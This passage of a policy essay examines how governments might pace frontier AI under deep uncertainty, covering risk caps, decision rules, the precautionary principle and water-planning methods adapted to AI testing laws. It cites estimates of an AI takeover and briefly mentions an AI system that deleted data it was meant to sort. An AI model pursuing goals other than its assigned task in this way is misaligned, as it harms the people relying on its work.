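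The speed limit gives the best guaranteed result, however the company learns and whichever preferences of this kind it has. Koh and Sanguanmoo also prove that it is the only policy with this guarantee that a government would have no reason to abandon later. A government might want to change a more complicated tax scheme after the company had responded, but it would keep the speed limit even without a binding promise.

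The guarantee holds even if the regulator knows little about the company, but the regulator still has to decide how dangerous the technology is. To set the limit, it needs a probability of harm and values for the possible benefits and losses, and people dispute these under deep uncertainty. Koh and Sanguanmoo do not say where the limit for AI should be or who should set it. With hindsight, they think the 2023 call for a pause on giant AI experiments was premature. The model also includes only one company, so it does not cover what happens if a rival ignores the limit.

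### A cap on danger and a limit on delay

In July 2026 more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately slowing automated AI development. The AI Futures Project, the research group headed by Daniel Kokotajlo, responded in August with proposals that the United States could adopt alone. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* lists four:

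- a temporary pause in improving frontier models, for instance by making companies use all their computing power to serve customers
- minimum shares of computing power, such as 70% for customers and 25% for safety research that companies must publish
- a rule that companies may use only older models for AI research, perhaps ones that finished training at least nine months earlier
- a cap on the risk of an existential catastrophe, such as 1% a month for each company

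The group considers the cap the best of these if regulators can make it work, because a company that found a safer method could move faster. Independent assessors with the same access as employees would estimate the risk. The group admits that companies would pressure the assessors, that a hostile government could use the assessments to punish a company it disliked, and that existing assessments do not produce numerical risk estimates.

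A cap of 1% a month also allows a lot of risk. If three companies each ran that risk for 18 months, the chance of a catastrophe would be about 42%. The AI Futures Project points out that American aviation rules allow only a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. It accepts such a high cap because, in its example, AI development at full speed carries a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover, and the cap would reduce this to around 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China.

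The need to stay ahead limits how long the United States can slow down. The group puts the American lead at four to eight months. It estimates that China would take about a year to catch up if American companies stopped, because much of China's progress comes from copying American models and methods. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has also called for slowing the development of frontier AI to give more time for safety research and testing.

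Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, asks whether a government can promise both to cap the danger and to limit the delay. The answer depends on how much each month of safety research reduces the danger. If research progresses quickly, a short delay greatly reduces the danger, but otherwise meeting the same cap could take years.

Gan's scenario begins when AI can fully automate software engineering and ends when AI surpasses top human experts at virtually every cognitive task. At full speed, the scenario lasts 18 months. He measures danger as a hazard rate, the rate per month at which a catastrophe would occur if it had not occurred already. Without any safety research, the last model in the scenario would have a hazard rate of 2.82 a month, so a catastrophe would probably happen within about eight days. Gan caps the rate at 0.0492 a month for three companies together,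 or about 1.6% each.

The minimum time for safety research follows in four steps:

1. The last model's hazard is about 57 times the cap (2.82 ÷ 0.0492).
2. Safety research must therefore halve the hazard about 5.8 times, since 2 to the power of 5.8 is roughly 57.
3. If the company puts all its computing power into safety research, each halving takes 2.9 months, so the work takes at least 17.2 months (before rounding).
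4. The 18 months of development plus a permitted delay of 12 leave 30 months, so there is enough time.

There is enough time only if safety research is about as productive as Gan assumes. At half that productivity, the halvings would take about 34 months, and the government could not keep both promises under any rule. It would have to accept a delay of more than 16 months instead of 12, or raise the cap by at least two-thirds. Keeping both promises would require at least 57% of the assumed productivity (17.2 ÷ 30). The real minimum is higher, because this calculation assumes the company uses all its computing power for safety research, which would leave none to develop the model.

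Gan therefore works out a plan that a company could follow. For the first 12 months, the company does only safety research on its existing model. Then it follows the 18-month development path it would have taken at full speed. Its computing power quadruples in a year, so research that would have used half of it now needs only an eighth, leaving the rest for safety research. With this plan, the company keeps both promises if productivity is at least 0.69 of the assumed figure. Gan does not establish whether any plan would work if productivity is between 0.57 and 0.69 of that figure.

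| Plan | Productivity of safety research (assumed figure = 1) | Chance of catastrophe | Customer services lost over five years |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Full speed | 1 | 75% | none |
| 12 months of safety research first, then all spare computing power for safety | 0.69 | 8% | 13% |
| The same plan | 1 | 2% | 13% |
| 7.5 months of safety research first, with some computing power left for customers | 1 | 8% | 4.1% |

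Although the loss is only 13%, customers would get no service at all for the first 30 months. If the government had good evidence that safety research was as productive as Gan assumes, it could choose the plan in the last row, which has a smaller loss. Better evidence about productivity is therefore very valuable, even if it does not directly make any model safer.

The inputs to these calculations are the AI Futures Project's judgments, not measurements. Gan takes the group's estimate that regulation could reduce the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 40%, treats the regulation as a 12-month pause, and calculates how productive safety research would have to be to achieve this. Each month of research at the usual level would have to remove 8.3% of all later danger. The scenario shows what follows if the group is right, but it is not evidence that safety research works this well.

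Other forecasts of catastrophe are much lower. Gan cites surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5% to 10%. If every hazard in his scenario were a tenth as large, the chance of catastrophe at full speed would be about 13%. With the same cap and the same productivity, the required research would then take at least 7.4 months instead of 17.2. So someone who thinks the danger is lower should also think the cap is easier to meet.

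Slowing down can even increase the danger if safety research achieves nothing. Each advance to a stronger model carries a risk that a slower pace doesn't change. Operating a dangerous model adds to the risk every month, so a slower company is exposed for longer. In Gan's scenario with useless safety research, the minimum shares of computing power raise the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, and the rule about older models raises it by 16.8 points.

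People also disagree about when to slow down. The AI Futures Project cares most about slowing down late, when the danger is greatest and more capable models can help with safety research. In Gan's main scenario, a 12-month pause for safety research works best at the start, when the existing model is still fairly safe and everything learned protects all later models. If safety research becomes three times as productive by the end and half of the early knowledge becomes useless for later models, the best time to pause moves to about nine months in. Even then, waiting only lowers the chance of catastrophe from 30% to 27%. Nobody knows how well today's safety methods will carry over to much stronger models, but the scenario gives a reason not to postpone the research itself.

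The model understates how hard enforcement would be. Gan assumes that companies obey and that assessors can measure the hazard. But testers cannot yet reliably measure the time horizons of the best AI models, and a monthly chance of catastrophe is much harder to estimate. Companies could also relabel capability research as safety research. Gan represents the rival only as a 12-month limit on delay, although a real rival might speed up, slow down or steal the leading model.

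### Rivals, and when waiting pays

A rival can take away the benefit of waiting. Suppose two countries face the choice in the first example, with a 15% chance of harm, and any damage would hit both countries if either deployed the system. If both wait and learn whether it is harmful, each gets 8.5 on average. If only one waits, it still suffers any damage but gets one period of benefits instead of two, for an average of −5. Deploying is worth an average of 5 whatever the other country does. Each country should therefore deploy unless it trusts the other to wait.

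Now suppose being the only one to deploy in the first period brings an extra 5. Deploying while the other country waits is then worth 10, which is more than 8.5. Each country does better by deploying, whatever the other does, so both deploy and get 5, although both would have been better off if both had waited. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applies the term to the leading AI companies. It reports that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said the company had paused training after a security breach involving Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Altman also said developers may have to pace AI to give society time to prepare. Leo Gao, who works at OpenAI, said companies must coordinate to slow the race.

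Coordination helps only if each side can check what the other is doing. The AI Futures Project thinks an international agreement could gain years of extra time, compared with about one year if the United States acted alone, but it would take longer to set up. The group also argues that a unilateral slowdown could lengthen the American lead if companies used the time to improve security, since China could otherwise steal the strongest models soon after they are built. That is plausible, but it depends on companies improving their security faster than China improves its models.

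A government can benefit when a rival rolls out an AI system quickly. If a bad tutoring system harms only the country that adopts it, other countries can wait and see how its pupils do. In the example, waiting is then worth 8.5 again, even though the harm shows up only in use, because another country is using the system. The results apply elsewhere only if the schools are similar and the first country publishes them honestly.

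A government can therefore have good reason to delay one AI decision and hurry another. The release of a powerful open-weight model cannot be undone, and a few months of testing beforehand may reveal dangers while there is still time to prevent them. The delay achieves much less if a similar model is already available to download. There is less reason to wait with an assistant that helps hospitals schedule appointments. Laboratory tests can reveal little about how staff and patients will use it, and a hospital that keeps its old system running can switch back. If a ministry postpones even a small trial, it will probably know no more about the assistant a year later, while patients continue to wait on the phone to book appointments.

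## How can a government choose without reliable probabilities?

The calculations about waiting all needed a probability of harm. Under deep uncertainty, a government's advisers may offer figures that differ a hundredfold, or refuse to offer any. Decision theorists have proposed several rules for this situation, and the rules can lead to different policies even when everyone agrees on what each policy would do.

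### Four rules and one table

A government deciding what to do about frontier models could wait, build capacity by hiring testers and securing access to new models, or pass a strict licensing law now. The invented payoffs below show how each policy would turn out if AI capabilities levelled off, advanced steadily or advanced rapidly. Negative numbers are losses.

| Policy | Plateau | Steady advance | Rapid advance |
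|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Wait | 10 | 7 | −40 |
| Build capacity | 9 | 7 | −10 |
| License strictly now | 4 | 4 | −5 |

The usual rule is to choose the policy with the highest expected value, which is the average of its payoffs weighted by their probabilities. Let *p* be the probability of rapid advance, and suppose the other two futures are equally likely. The expected values are then:

- wait: 8.5 − 48.5*p*
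- build capacity: 8 − 18*p*
- license: 4 − 9*p*

Building capacity is best whenever *p* is between about 1.6% and 44%. The government should wait if *p* is lower and license if it is higher. Two advisers who put the probability of rapid advance at 2% and 40% would therefore both recommend building capacity.

Maximin needs no probabilities. A government that follows it chooses the policy whose worst result is least bad. Here the worst results are −40, −10 and −5, so the government would license, even though licensing scores 5 points lower than building capacity in a plateau and 3 points lower in a steady advance. The size of the improvement in the worst result doesn't affect the choice. If licensing scored −9.9 under rapid advance, the government would still give up the same points in the other two scenarios to gain a tenth of a point in this one.

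Under minimax regret, a government compares each policy with the best one in the same future and chooses the policy whose largest regret is smallest. Waiting has a regret of 35 under rapid advance, because it loses 40 when licensing would have lost 5. The largest regrets are 35 for waiting, 5 for capacity and 6 for licensing, so the government would build capacity.

Robust satisficing means setting a standard for an acceptable result and choosing the policy that meets it in the most futures. Researchers at RAND recommend it as part of their planning method, Robust Decision Making, and usually define the standard by regret. If a regret of up to 5 is acceptable, capacity meets the standard in all three futures, and each of the other policies meets it in two. But if the standard is to lose no more than 5 points, only licensing meets it in all three. In *Tough enough?* (2020), the philosophers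 Mogensen and Thorstad found no guidance from RAND's researchers on how small the regret has to be, so the government presumably has to decide.

### How a rejected option can change the choice

A flaw of minimax regret is that adding an option can change the regret of the existing ones. Suppose an adviser suggests a complete pause in frontier development, which would score −20 in a plateau, −20 in a steady advance and 10 in a rapid one. The best possible result under rapid advance rises from −5 to 10, so the regret of every other policy in that future rises by 15.

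| Policy | Largest regret without the pause | Largest regret with it |
|---|---:|---:|
| Wait | 35 | 50 |
| Build capacity | 5 | 20 |
| License strictly now | 6 | 15 |
| Pause | – | 30 |

The government rejects the pause but switches from capacity to licensing, even though neither policy has changed and nobody has learned anything about AI. A lobbyist who wanted licensing could therefore get it by proposing a pause that nobody would adopt.

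This violates a condition that the economist Amartya Sen called property alpha. *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* (Stewart, 2024) states it as the requirement that an acceptable option remain acceptable when other options are removed. Licensing is acceptable here only while the pause is on the list. A defender of minimax regret could answer that the pause shows how much better a rapid advance might have gone, and that a minister may reasonably regret missing that outcome. But the minister would still struggle to explain to Parliament why a rejected option made licensing better than capacity. Expected value and maximin avoid this problem because they score each policy on its own payoffs.

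Robust satisficing has the same problem if regret sets the standard. With the pause on the list, capacity meets the standard of 5 in only two futures, the same number as waiting, so adding the most cautious policy makes the least cautious one competitive again. Mogensen and Thorstad recommend a fixed standard instead, especially for catastrophes. They point out that people would call an uninhabitable planet a catastrophe even if they learned that nobody could have prevented it.

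### Does robustness avoid probabilities?

Mogensen and Thorstad suspect that counting the futures in which a policy does well implicitly reintroduces probabilities. Suppose the government cannot hire enough testers, so its only choices are waiting and licensing. With an acceptable regret of 5, waiting passes in a plateau and a steady advance, while licensing passes in a steady advance and a rapid one, so they tie. If an analyst then divides the rapid advance into two futures, one caused by more chips and one by AI research speeding itself up, licensing passes in three futures out of four and waiting in two. Dividing the plateau instead would make waiting the winner.

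Counting each future once has the same effect as treating all futures as equally likely. To avoid this, the philosophers consider counting probability estimates instead. An analyst would take every estimate the evidence allows and choose the policy whose expected value is acceptable under the most estimates. The philosophers argue that if no single estimate is correct, the share of estimates under which a policy is acceptable is not itself a probability, though they are unsure how many people this will persuade. The argument also does not apply to counting futures, because exactly one future will happen.

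Mogensen and Thorstad do find a good reason to count the futures in which a policy is acceptable rather than those in which it is best. Capacity is best in only one of the three futures, and even there it ties with waiting, so a count of first places would favour waiting. They compare counting first places to an election in which 60% of voters want a carbon tax combined with a subsidy and 40% want the tax alone. If the ballot lists two versions of the combined policy, its supporters may split evenly between them, and the tax alone will win. This is less likely if voters can approve every option they find acceptable. Policies are easy to split in this way because anyone can write several versions of a licensing law.

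Robust satisficing can also approve a wasteful policy. A badly run programme to build capacity might score 8, 6 and −10. It is never better than the original programme and is worse in two futures, yet its regrets of 2, 1 and 5 all pass. Mogensen and Thorstad suggest using the rule to screen out unacceptable policies and choosing among the rest on other grounds. That seems right, though it gives the rule a smaller role. They also note that planning methods built on the rule were too new to have a record of good long-term decisions, so the rule's appeal rests mainly on intuition.

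### The precautionary principle

Without reliable probabilities, many people would choose caution. The precautionary principle puts that response into law and policy, but its versions differ greatly in strength. Their common theme, according to the legal scholar Adrian Vermeule in *Precautionary Constitutionalism*, is that people who favour a possibly unsafe technology or policy should bear the burden of uncertainty.

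The Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992, contains a weak version of the precautionary principle: where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against it. A government can use this principle to answer anyone who opposes a testing law only because nobody has proved that frontier models are dangerous, but the principle does not show that the law is worth its cost.

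The Wingspread Statement, which a group of scientists, lawyers and environmental campaigners issued in 1998, sets out a stronger version of the precautionary principle, in which the proponent of an activity should bear the burden of proof. Under a strict reading, a developer would have to prove a model safe before releasing it, and that requirement would in practice prohibit most frontier models.

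In *The Paralyzing Principle*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that every choice carries risks, so anyone who tried to guard against all of them would have to forbid every step, "including no step at all". A licensing law might delay a medicine or a tool that finds flaws in hospital software, and people might die as a result. If the government waits, a dangerous model might reach the public. Nobody can prove either course safe, so a strong precautionary principle applied to both would prohibit both.

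Supporters can avoid the contradiction by applying the principle to new technologies but not to the rules that restrict them. They then need a reason to think that wrongly delaying a technology would do less harm than wrongly allowing it. Their case for this is much stronger for an open-weight release than for a hospital's scheduling assistant.

Sunstein does accept a narrower rule for catastrophes. As Sunstein (2020), in *Maximin*, puts it, maximin is generally "a terrible idea" for regulation because it is likely to reduce well-being, but it can be attractive under any of four conditions:

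- The worst case is very bad and not improbable.
- The worst case is highly improbable, but so bad that preventing it may be worthwhile on average.
- Very bad outcomes are more probable than merely bad ones.
- Nobody can assign probabilities to the outcomes.

Under the first two conditions, ordinary cost-benefit analysis may recommend the same precautions, so maximin adds little. Under the others, maximin can change the recommendation, but Sunstein warns of difficulties if removing the danger would be very expensive or would sacrifice very large gains. AI could plausibly produce both worst cases and their opposite, the unlikely but enormous benefits he calls "miracles".

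The philosopher John Rawls had defended maximin on similar terms in *A Theory of Justice*, arguing that it makes most sense when people lack reliable probabilities, care little about doing better than the guaranteed minimum, and could otherwise face a result they could hardly accept. In the invented table, this argument gives a government good reason not to wait, since capacity prevents 30 points of loss under rapid advance and adds only one point in a plateau. The case for licensing as well is much weaker. It would prevent another 5 points of loss but add 5 in a plateau and 3 in a steady advance, and most governments would care about those added losses.

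Maximin also fails when no policy can rule out the worst case. *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis* (Phillips-Robins, 2022) gives the example of a pandemic, which many measures make less likely but none can rule out. The same may be true of AI. If human extinction remained possible under waiting, capacity and licensing, all three would have the same worst result, and maximin could not separate them. Someone might still favour licensing because it makes extinction less likely, but that argument relies on probabilities, which maximin does not use.

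### Can estimates of extinction risk guide policy?

In 2024, Narayanan and Kapoor argued in AI as Normal Technology that estimates of extinction risk from AI could not guide policy. No past events resemble extinction caused by AI, so forecasters have no record to work from. Astronomers can estimate the risk of a huge asteroid impact from physics and the frequency of small impacts, but nobody has a comparable theory of AI. Forecasters therefore rely on personal judgment, and their judgments vary widely. In a forecasting tournament in late 2022, the median AI expert put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median forecaster with a strong record put it at 0.38%. A quarter of the AI experts said 12% or more, and another quarter said 0.25% or less.

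A government could not tell from forecasters' records whose estimates of unlikely dangers to trust. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never reports a figure below 1%. Under a common scoring rule, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that this forecaster was worse. So someone could habitually report one-in-a-million dangers as one in a hundred and still have an excellent record. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a democratic state should not restrict people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

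The law professor Matthew Tokson (2024), in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, replied that governments have long acted on risks they could not quantify precisely, including climate change, pandemics and genetic modification. He thinks the principle against basing laws on controversial beliefs would invalidate a huge number of existing laws. When a technology poses a nontrivial risk of catastrophe and nobody can calculate its costs and benefits, he recommends maximin, which means choosing the option with the least bad worst case. He thinks this justifies meaningful regulation of AI now.

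Tokson also thinks the risk is less mysterious than his opponents claim. A forecaster can separately estimate the probability that people will build AI more capable than themselves, that it will pursue the wrong goals, and that humanity would then die out. Multiplying the three gives the overall risk. Each step has precedents. Computers already beat people at chess, one AI system trained to sort data deleted it instead, and humans have driven many less capable species to extinction.

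A government need not wait for a precise estimate of a danger before acting, as the limits on lead in petrol show. But precedents like this are evidence that such action is common and lawful, not that it turns out well. President Ford's swine flu vaccination programme was also a response to a danger that nobody could measure, and it went badly.

Breaking the risk into steps helps less than Tokson hopes. If reasonable estimates for each of the three steps run from 10% to 90%, the combined probability runs from 0.1% to about 73%. A list of AI systems that pursued the wrong goals is also weak evidence of how often this happens unless someone counts the systems that did not. Tokson says that most AI experts in one survey put the chance of extinction or something equivalent at 10% or more. The experts in the tournament gave a median of 3%, so the answer depends heavily on who is asked and how.

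His two arguments also conflict. Maximin is meant for cases without usable probabilities, and if Tokson's method works, AI does have usable probabilities. If the method put the probability of rapid advance in the invented table at 10%, the expected values would be 3.65 for waiting, 6.2 for capacity and 3.1 for licensing. The government should then build capacity, whereas under maximin it would choose licensing.

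Maximin also relies on disputed payoffs. Narayanan and Kapoor argue in a later essay, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, that people disagree even about whether some policies would help or harm. Restricting powerful models to a few companies might help contain a superintelligence, but it would also concentrate power, and one flaw in a widely used model could expose every service built on it. If these harms lowered licensing's score under rapid advance from −5 to −15, a government using maximin would switch from licensing to capacity.

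Narayanan and Kapoor's rule, that policies should be helpful on balance even if the risk is negligible, also has a weakness. In the table, if rapid advance is impossible, capacity is worth 8 on average and waiting is worth 8.5. Taken literally, the rule would have a government reject capacity to save half a point, although capacity would prevent 30 points of loss if rapid advance did happen. A reader commenting on their essay raised a similar objection, asking whether policies should also be helpful if the risk is high. A government could fix the rule by accepting a small loss, but to decide how small, it has to ask how likely rapid advance is. To accept a loss of half a point, it only has to judge that the probability is more than about 1.6%, which is much easier than estimating the exact probability of extinction.

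The two sides have since moved closer, at least in principle. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, by the same two researchers, accepts that precaution is sometimes warranted, but argues that a measure needs a stronger justification if it restricts activity before any harm has appeared, burdens companies that do not cause the harm themselves, or bypasses normal lawmaking. Strict licensing does the first two, so it would need a strong justification, while hiring testers would need very little.

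*A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, by a product manager at the forecasting platform Metaculus, argues that stating probabilities makes people accountable because it shows who consistently predicts AI progress well. This is a good reason to publish forecasts that can be checked within a few years, which Narayanan and Kapoor also support. It does not apply to extinction, because no forecaster can build up a record of predicting it.

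In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in a World of Uncertainty*, Howell (2024) prefers insurance and redress after harm occurs to risk management beforehand, because nobody can foresee many of the harms of generative AI. That could work well for someone whose bank wrongly refuses a loan because of a faulty model, but it would fail in a catastrophe too large for any insurer to pay for.

### Does every choice imply a probability?

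Bayesians, who treat probabilities as degrees of belief, think all of these rules start from a mistake. Phillips-Robins argues that policymakers cannot avoid probabilities, because every policy, including doing nothing, is an implicit bet on what will happen. In the invented example, if a plateau and a steady advance are equally likely, a government that licenses is acting as if rapid advance had a probability above 44%, even though its ministers may say they have no idea how likely it is.

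The "Dutch book" argument is meant to show that people who ignore the rules of probability will lose out. Suppose a minister would pay £40 for a ticket that pays £100 if AI advances rapidly, and £70 for one that pays £100 if it does not. A minister who buys both spends £110 and gets back £100 whatever happens. To avoid this sure loss, the two prices must add up to £100, just as the probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to 100%. Critics object that a sensible person can refuse strange bets. Phillips-Robins answers that a policymaker cannot refuse to choose a policy.

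This is a strong argument against minimax regret. The government in the example chose capacity over licensing, then chose licensing over capacity after someone mentioned a pause. Unless the two policies are exactly tied, no set of probabilities makes both choices right.

The argument is weaker as a case against deep uncertainty itself. A government that builds capacity reveals only that it is acting as if rapid advance had a probability between 1.6% and 44%, and it can choose consistently without settling on a number. Consistency also doesn't make a number trustworthy. Phillips-Robins quotes the social theorist Jon Elster, who said one could get a political scientist to state the probability that Norway will be a democracy in the year 3000, but doubted that anyone would act on it. Phillips-Robins replies that people should improve poor estimates instead of abandoning them, since rules of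 thumb such as maximin suffer from the same human biases. That is good advice where evidence is likely to arrive, but it helps less with a question on which AI experts and skilled forecasters barely changed their views after months of argument.

Phillips-Robins does not want governments to rely on numbers alone. In some fields, extreme events are far more common than a bell curve would suggest. If there is a 5% chance that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the planet by more than five degrees, a bell curve leaves little chance of warming above about six degrees, while another plausible curve gives a chance of more than 1% that warming would exceed ten degrees. Scientists may not know which curve is right, yet the choice can determine the result of the whole calculation. So when a case depends on tiny chances of enormous losses, he wants agencies to support it with an argument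 in words.

### Weighing first, then taking precautions

A government can use the probabilities it has and still be cautious about the rest. Stewart proves that a strict form of precaution, in which a government always rejects the policy that is sufficiently more likely to cause a catastrophe, leaves no room for trade-offs, however large the benefits. This remains true even when some probabilities and values cannot be compared. He therefore considers a two-step approach that draws on the work of the philosopher Isaac Levi. The government first keeps every policy that would be best under at least one reasonable set of probabilities, then uses a cautious rule to choose among them.

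In the invented example, suppose the government's advisers agree only that the probability of rapid advance is between 5% and 30%. Capacity is the best option throughout that range, so the government doesn't need a precautionary rule to choose it. If the range is 1% to 30%, waiting also passes the first step, and maximin then favours capacity. Licensing is chosen only if the range extends above 44%, for example from 20% to 60%. The advisers still have to agree on a range, and someone who wants licensing has a reason to argue for a high upper limit. But they would at least be arguing about evidence, and a one-in-a-million possibility could no longer decide the policy by itself.

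### What belongs in the table

All these rules start from a finished table, and filling in the table is often harder than choosing from it. Helgeson (2018), in *Structuring Decisions Under Deep Uncertainty*, points out that someone must first identify every policy worth considering, every uncertainty that matters and the result of each combination. He suggests that this earlier work accounts for more of the difficulty as uncertainty deepens, and decision theory offers little advice on how to do it.

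Finding a better option can matter more than changing the decision rule. Suppose an official proposes a licensing law that lapses after two years unless Parliament renews it, and the law would score 7 in a plateau, 6 in a steady advance and −6 in a rapid one. Its largest regret is 3, so a government using minimax regret would now prefer it to capacity. It also has the highest expected value if the probability of rapid advance is between about 27% and 71%. Even a government using maximin would give up only one point in the worst case by choosing it over strict licensing, and would gain 3 points in a plateau and 2 in a steady advance.

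## How do planning methods for deep uncertainty work, and what do they say about AI?

Several planning methods help people draw up such a table and improve the policies in it. Two of the best known are RAND's Robust Decision Making (RDM) and Dynamic Adaptive Policy Pathways, which Dutch researchers developed for water management. Governments have used both mainly to manage rivers and floods. Attempts to plan for AI in a similar way are recent and much rougher.

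### Robust Decision Making

Instead of predicting first, analysts using RDM start with a plan, often the one an agency already has, and look for the futures in which it fails. Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013), in *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, call this running the analysis "backward". The work goes as follows:

1. The people involved list their goals, their options, the uncertainties, and one or more models of how actions lead to results.
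2. Analysts use the models to run each option through hundreds or thousands of futures, each with different assumptions.
3. They search the results for the conditions under which a plan fails.
4. They revise the plan to cope with those conditions and run it again.
5. They show what each version would cost and which failures it would prevent, so that the people involved can choose.

The Inland Empire Utilities Agency, a water wholesaler in a fast-growing part of Southern California, tried this in 2007. Its existing plan was to increase groundwater use by 75% and recycled water use by 600%, and didn't account for climate change. RAND's researchers ran the plan through 200 futures, and it failed in 120 of them. The agency counted the plan as a failure if its total cost, including the cost of any shortages, was at least 20% above the best estimate.

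The researchers then looked for what the failures had in common. Three of the six uncertain factors mattered, but only in combination: at least 10% less rain and snow, at least 3% less of it soaking into underground reservoirs, and a larger effect of climate change on imported water than the agency expected. Next they tested a version of the plan in which the agency checked the gap between supply and demand every five years and acted if it had grown too wide. That change alone cut the failures to about 30. The agency chose a version that also expanded recycling and stored more water for dry years, which cut the failures to 25. By this count, most of the improvement came from the regular checks and the actions they triggered.

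The same steps could be applied to a testing law for frontier models. Here is an invented version small enough to work out by hand. The goal is that, once the law would be in force, Britain can usefully test every leading model and people there can still buy them. Three things are uncertain:

- capability pace, which may be 8, 14 or 28 points a year on Epoch AI's index
- the law's lead time, which may be 24, 30 or 42 months
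- the developers' response: they may accept tests in any case, accept them only if the law requires it, or accept voluntary tests but leave the country if a law compels them

This gives 27 futures (3 × 3 × 3). Suppose a set of tests stays useful until the best models have gained 40 points.

| Plan | Futures in which it meets the goal |
|---|---:|
| Compulsory tests, fixed when work on the law begins | 10 |
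| Compulsory tests, rewritten every year | 18 |
| Voluntary tests, rewritten every year | 18 |
| Voluntary tests, rewritten every year, with a legal power to use only against developers that refuse | 27 |

Fixed tests go out of date whenever the pace doubles, and also at the recent pace if the law takes 42 months, because models gain 49 points in that time. Rewriting the tests every year solves this problem, since models gain at most 28 points in a year. The remaining failures depend on how developers respond, and the last plan works under all three responses. It takes more work than purely voluntary testing, because Parliament has to pass a law that officials may never use.

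### The Colorado River

Planners on the Colorado River, which supplies nearly 40 million people, used RDM on a far larger scale. From 2010 to 2012 the US Bureau of Reclamation and seven states studied whether the river could meet demand until 2060. They combined past flows and climate projections with six projections of demand and two ways of running the reservoirs, which produced 23,508 futures. One goal was to keep Lake Mead, the reservoir behind the Hoover Dam, above 1,000 feet.

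The analysis found that, under existing management, this goal was at risk when the long-run flow averaged less than 15 million acre-feet a year and the flow during an eight-year drought averaged less than 13 million. (An acre-foot is about 1,230 cubic metres.) The planners then tested four packages of projects. Each year in the simulation, a manager checked the lake levels and the last five years' flow, and started the next project on the list if they had fallen too low. *New Colorado River Basin Study Examines Tremendous Challenges* (Groves, Fischbach and Bloom, 2012) reports that conservation in cities and on farms consistently helped, as did removing salt from groundwater.

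*Decision Science Can Help Address the Challenges of Long-Term Planning* (2022) notes that the drought on the river then proved unexpectedly long and severe. By July 2022 Lake Mead had fallen to about 1,040 feet. The study had identified the right danger, but that did not prevent the shortage. The bureau still plans this way. It is testing options for the rules that will apply after 2026 against 400 possible 30-year futures. According to Maven's Notebook's *A new lens on the Colorado River* (2025), the aim is to find the conditions that lead to bad results, not to predict which future will occur.

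### Adaptive pathways

Dynamic Adaptive Policy Pathways, which Marjolijn Haasnoot and colleagues set out in 2013, puts more weight on the order of decisions. Planners first estimate how much conditions can change before each measure stops meeting the goal. They then work out when that point might arrive in different futures and which other measures could take over. The result resembles a railway map, where each measure is a line and each point of failure is a station where the government has to change trains. The government chooses a first measure, prepares its successors, and monitors signposts to learn when to switch.

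Suppose voluntary testing by a small team would work until the best models have gained 40 points, and a larger, compulsory scheme would take 24 months to set up.

| Capability pace | Voluntary testing stops working | Latest start on the successor |
|---|---:|---:|
| 8 points a year | in 60 months | in 36 months |
| 14 points a year | in 34 months | in 10 months |
| 28 points a year | in 17 months | 7 months ago |

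At the two slower rates, the government can begin with the cheap measure and keep the other in reserve. If the pace has doubled, it is already too late to have the second measure ready when the first stops being enough. The government must then accept a gap, shorten the lead time, or fill the gap with a temporary measure.

The Environment Agency's Thames Estuary 2100 plan, published in 2012, applied this idea to London's flood defences before Haasnoot and colleagues gave the method its present form. The planners assumed that the sea would rise about 90 centimetres by 2100, but checked that their options could cope with a 2.7-metre rise in extreme water levels. They planned to maintain and raise existing defences first, rather than commit London to a new barrier straight away. They kept several later options open and chose ten indicators to monitor, including sea level and the condition of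 the defences. In 2023, after the plan's first full review, the agency brought forward the deadline for raising defences upstream of the Thames Barrier from 2065 to 2050.

So the agency did change its plan when it learned more, which few agencies do even though many plans promise it. It will take decades to learn whether the agency has changed the plan enough. Thames planners also have an advantage that AI policymakers may lack, because the sea rises slowly enough for them to bring a deadline forward by 15 years and still have more than 25 left.

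### Do these methods improve decisions?

The best evidence for these planning methods is that they sometimes expose a bad assumption. After the attacks of September 2001, insurers stopped covering commercial buildings against terrorism, so Congress agreed to share the losses from very large attacks. When the law came up for renewal in 2007, the Congressional Budget Office and the Treasury estimated that renewing it would cost taxpayers money. Both assumed that Congress would give uninsured owners nothing after an attack.

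RAND's researchers ran thousands of combinations of 17 uncertain factors. The results depended mostly on two of them, the chance of an attack causing more than $40 billion in losses and the share of uninsured losses that a future Congress would pay. The law saved taxpayers money at almost any share above zero. Congress renewed the law, and Lempert and colleagues count this as a success, although they are describing their own organisation's work and Congress might have renewed it anyway. The analysis was still useful because it showed that the official estimates depended on an assumption many people found unrealistic.

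The fall from 120 failures to 25 in California is weaker evidence, because both numbers come from the model that the researchers used to improve the plan. The result also depends on how analysts measure robustness. For Lake Mead, using a single measure to choose the rules for sharing shortages can lead to unexpected, severe shortages.

Other evidence shows that people use these methods, but not that they work. Lempert, Lawrence and colleagues (2024), in *The Use of Decision Making Under Deep Uncertainty in the IPCC*, trace their use by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. Testing whether RDM works would require comparing agencies that used it with similar agencies that did not, over many years. Even then, luck would make the results hard to interpret, because a robust policy helps mostly when things go badly. RDM's developers say its effects still need a fuller evaluation.

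### Scenarios for AI in 2030

Two official sets of AI scenarios could supply futures for such tests. The first came from the OECD in February 2026. Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, reviewed research, extended trends and interviewed nine experts. They describe four futures:

- Progress stalls, and AI can do many tasks that take people hours, but unreliably.
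- Progress slows, and AI completes well-defined tasks that take people hours or days.
- Progress continues, and AI does many professional computer tasks that take people a month.
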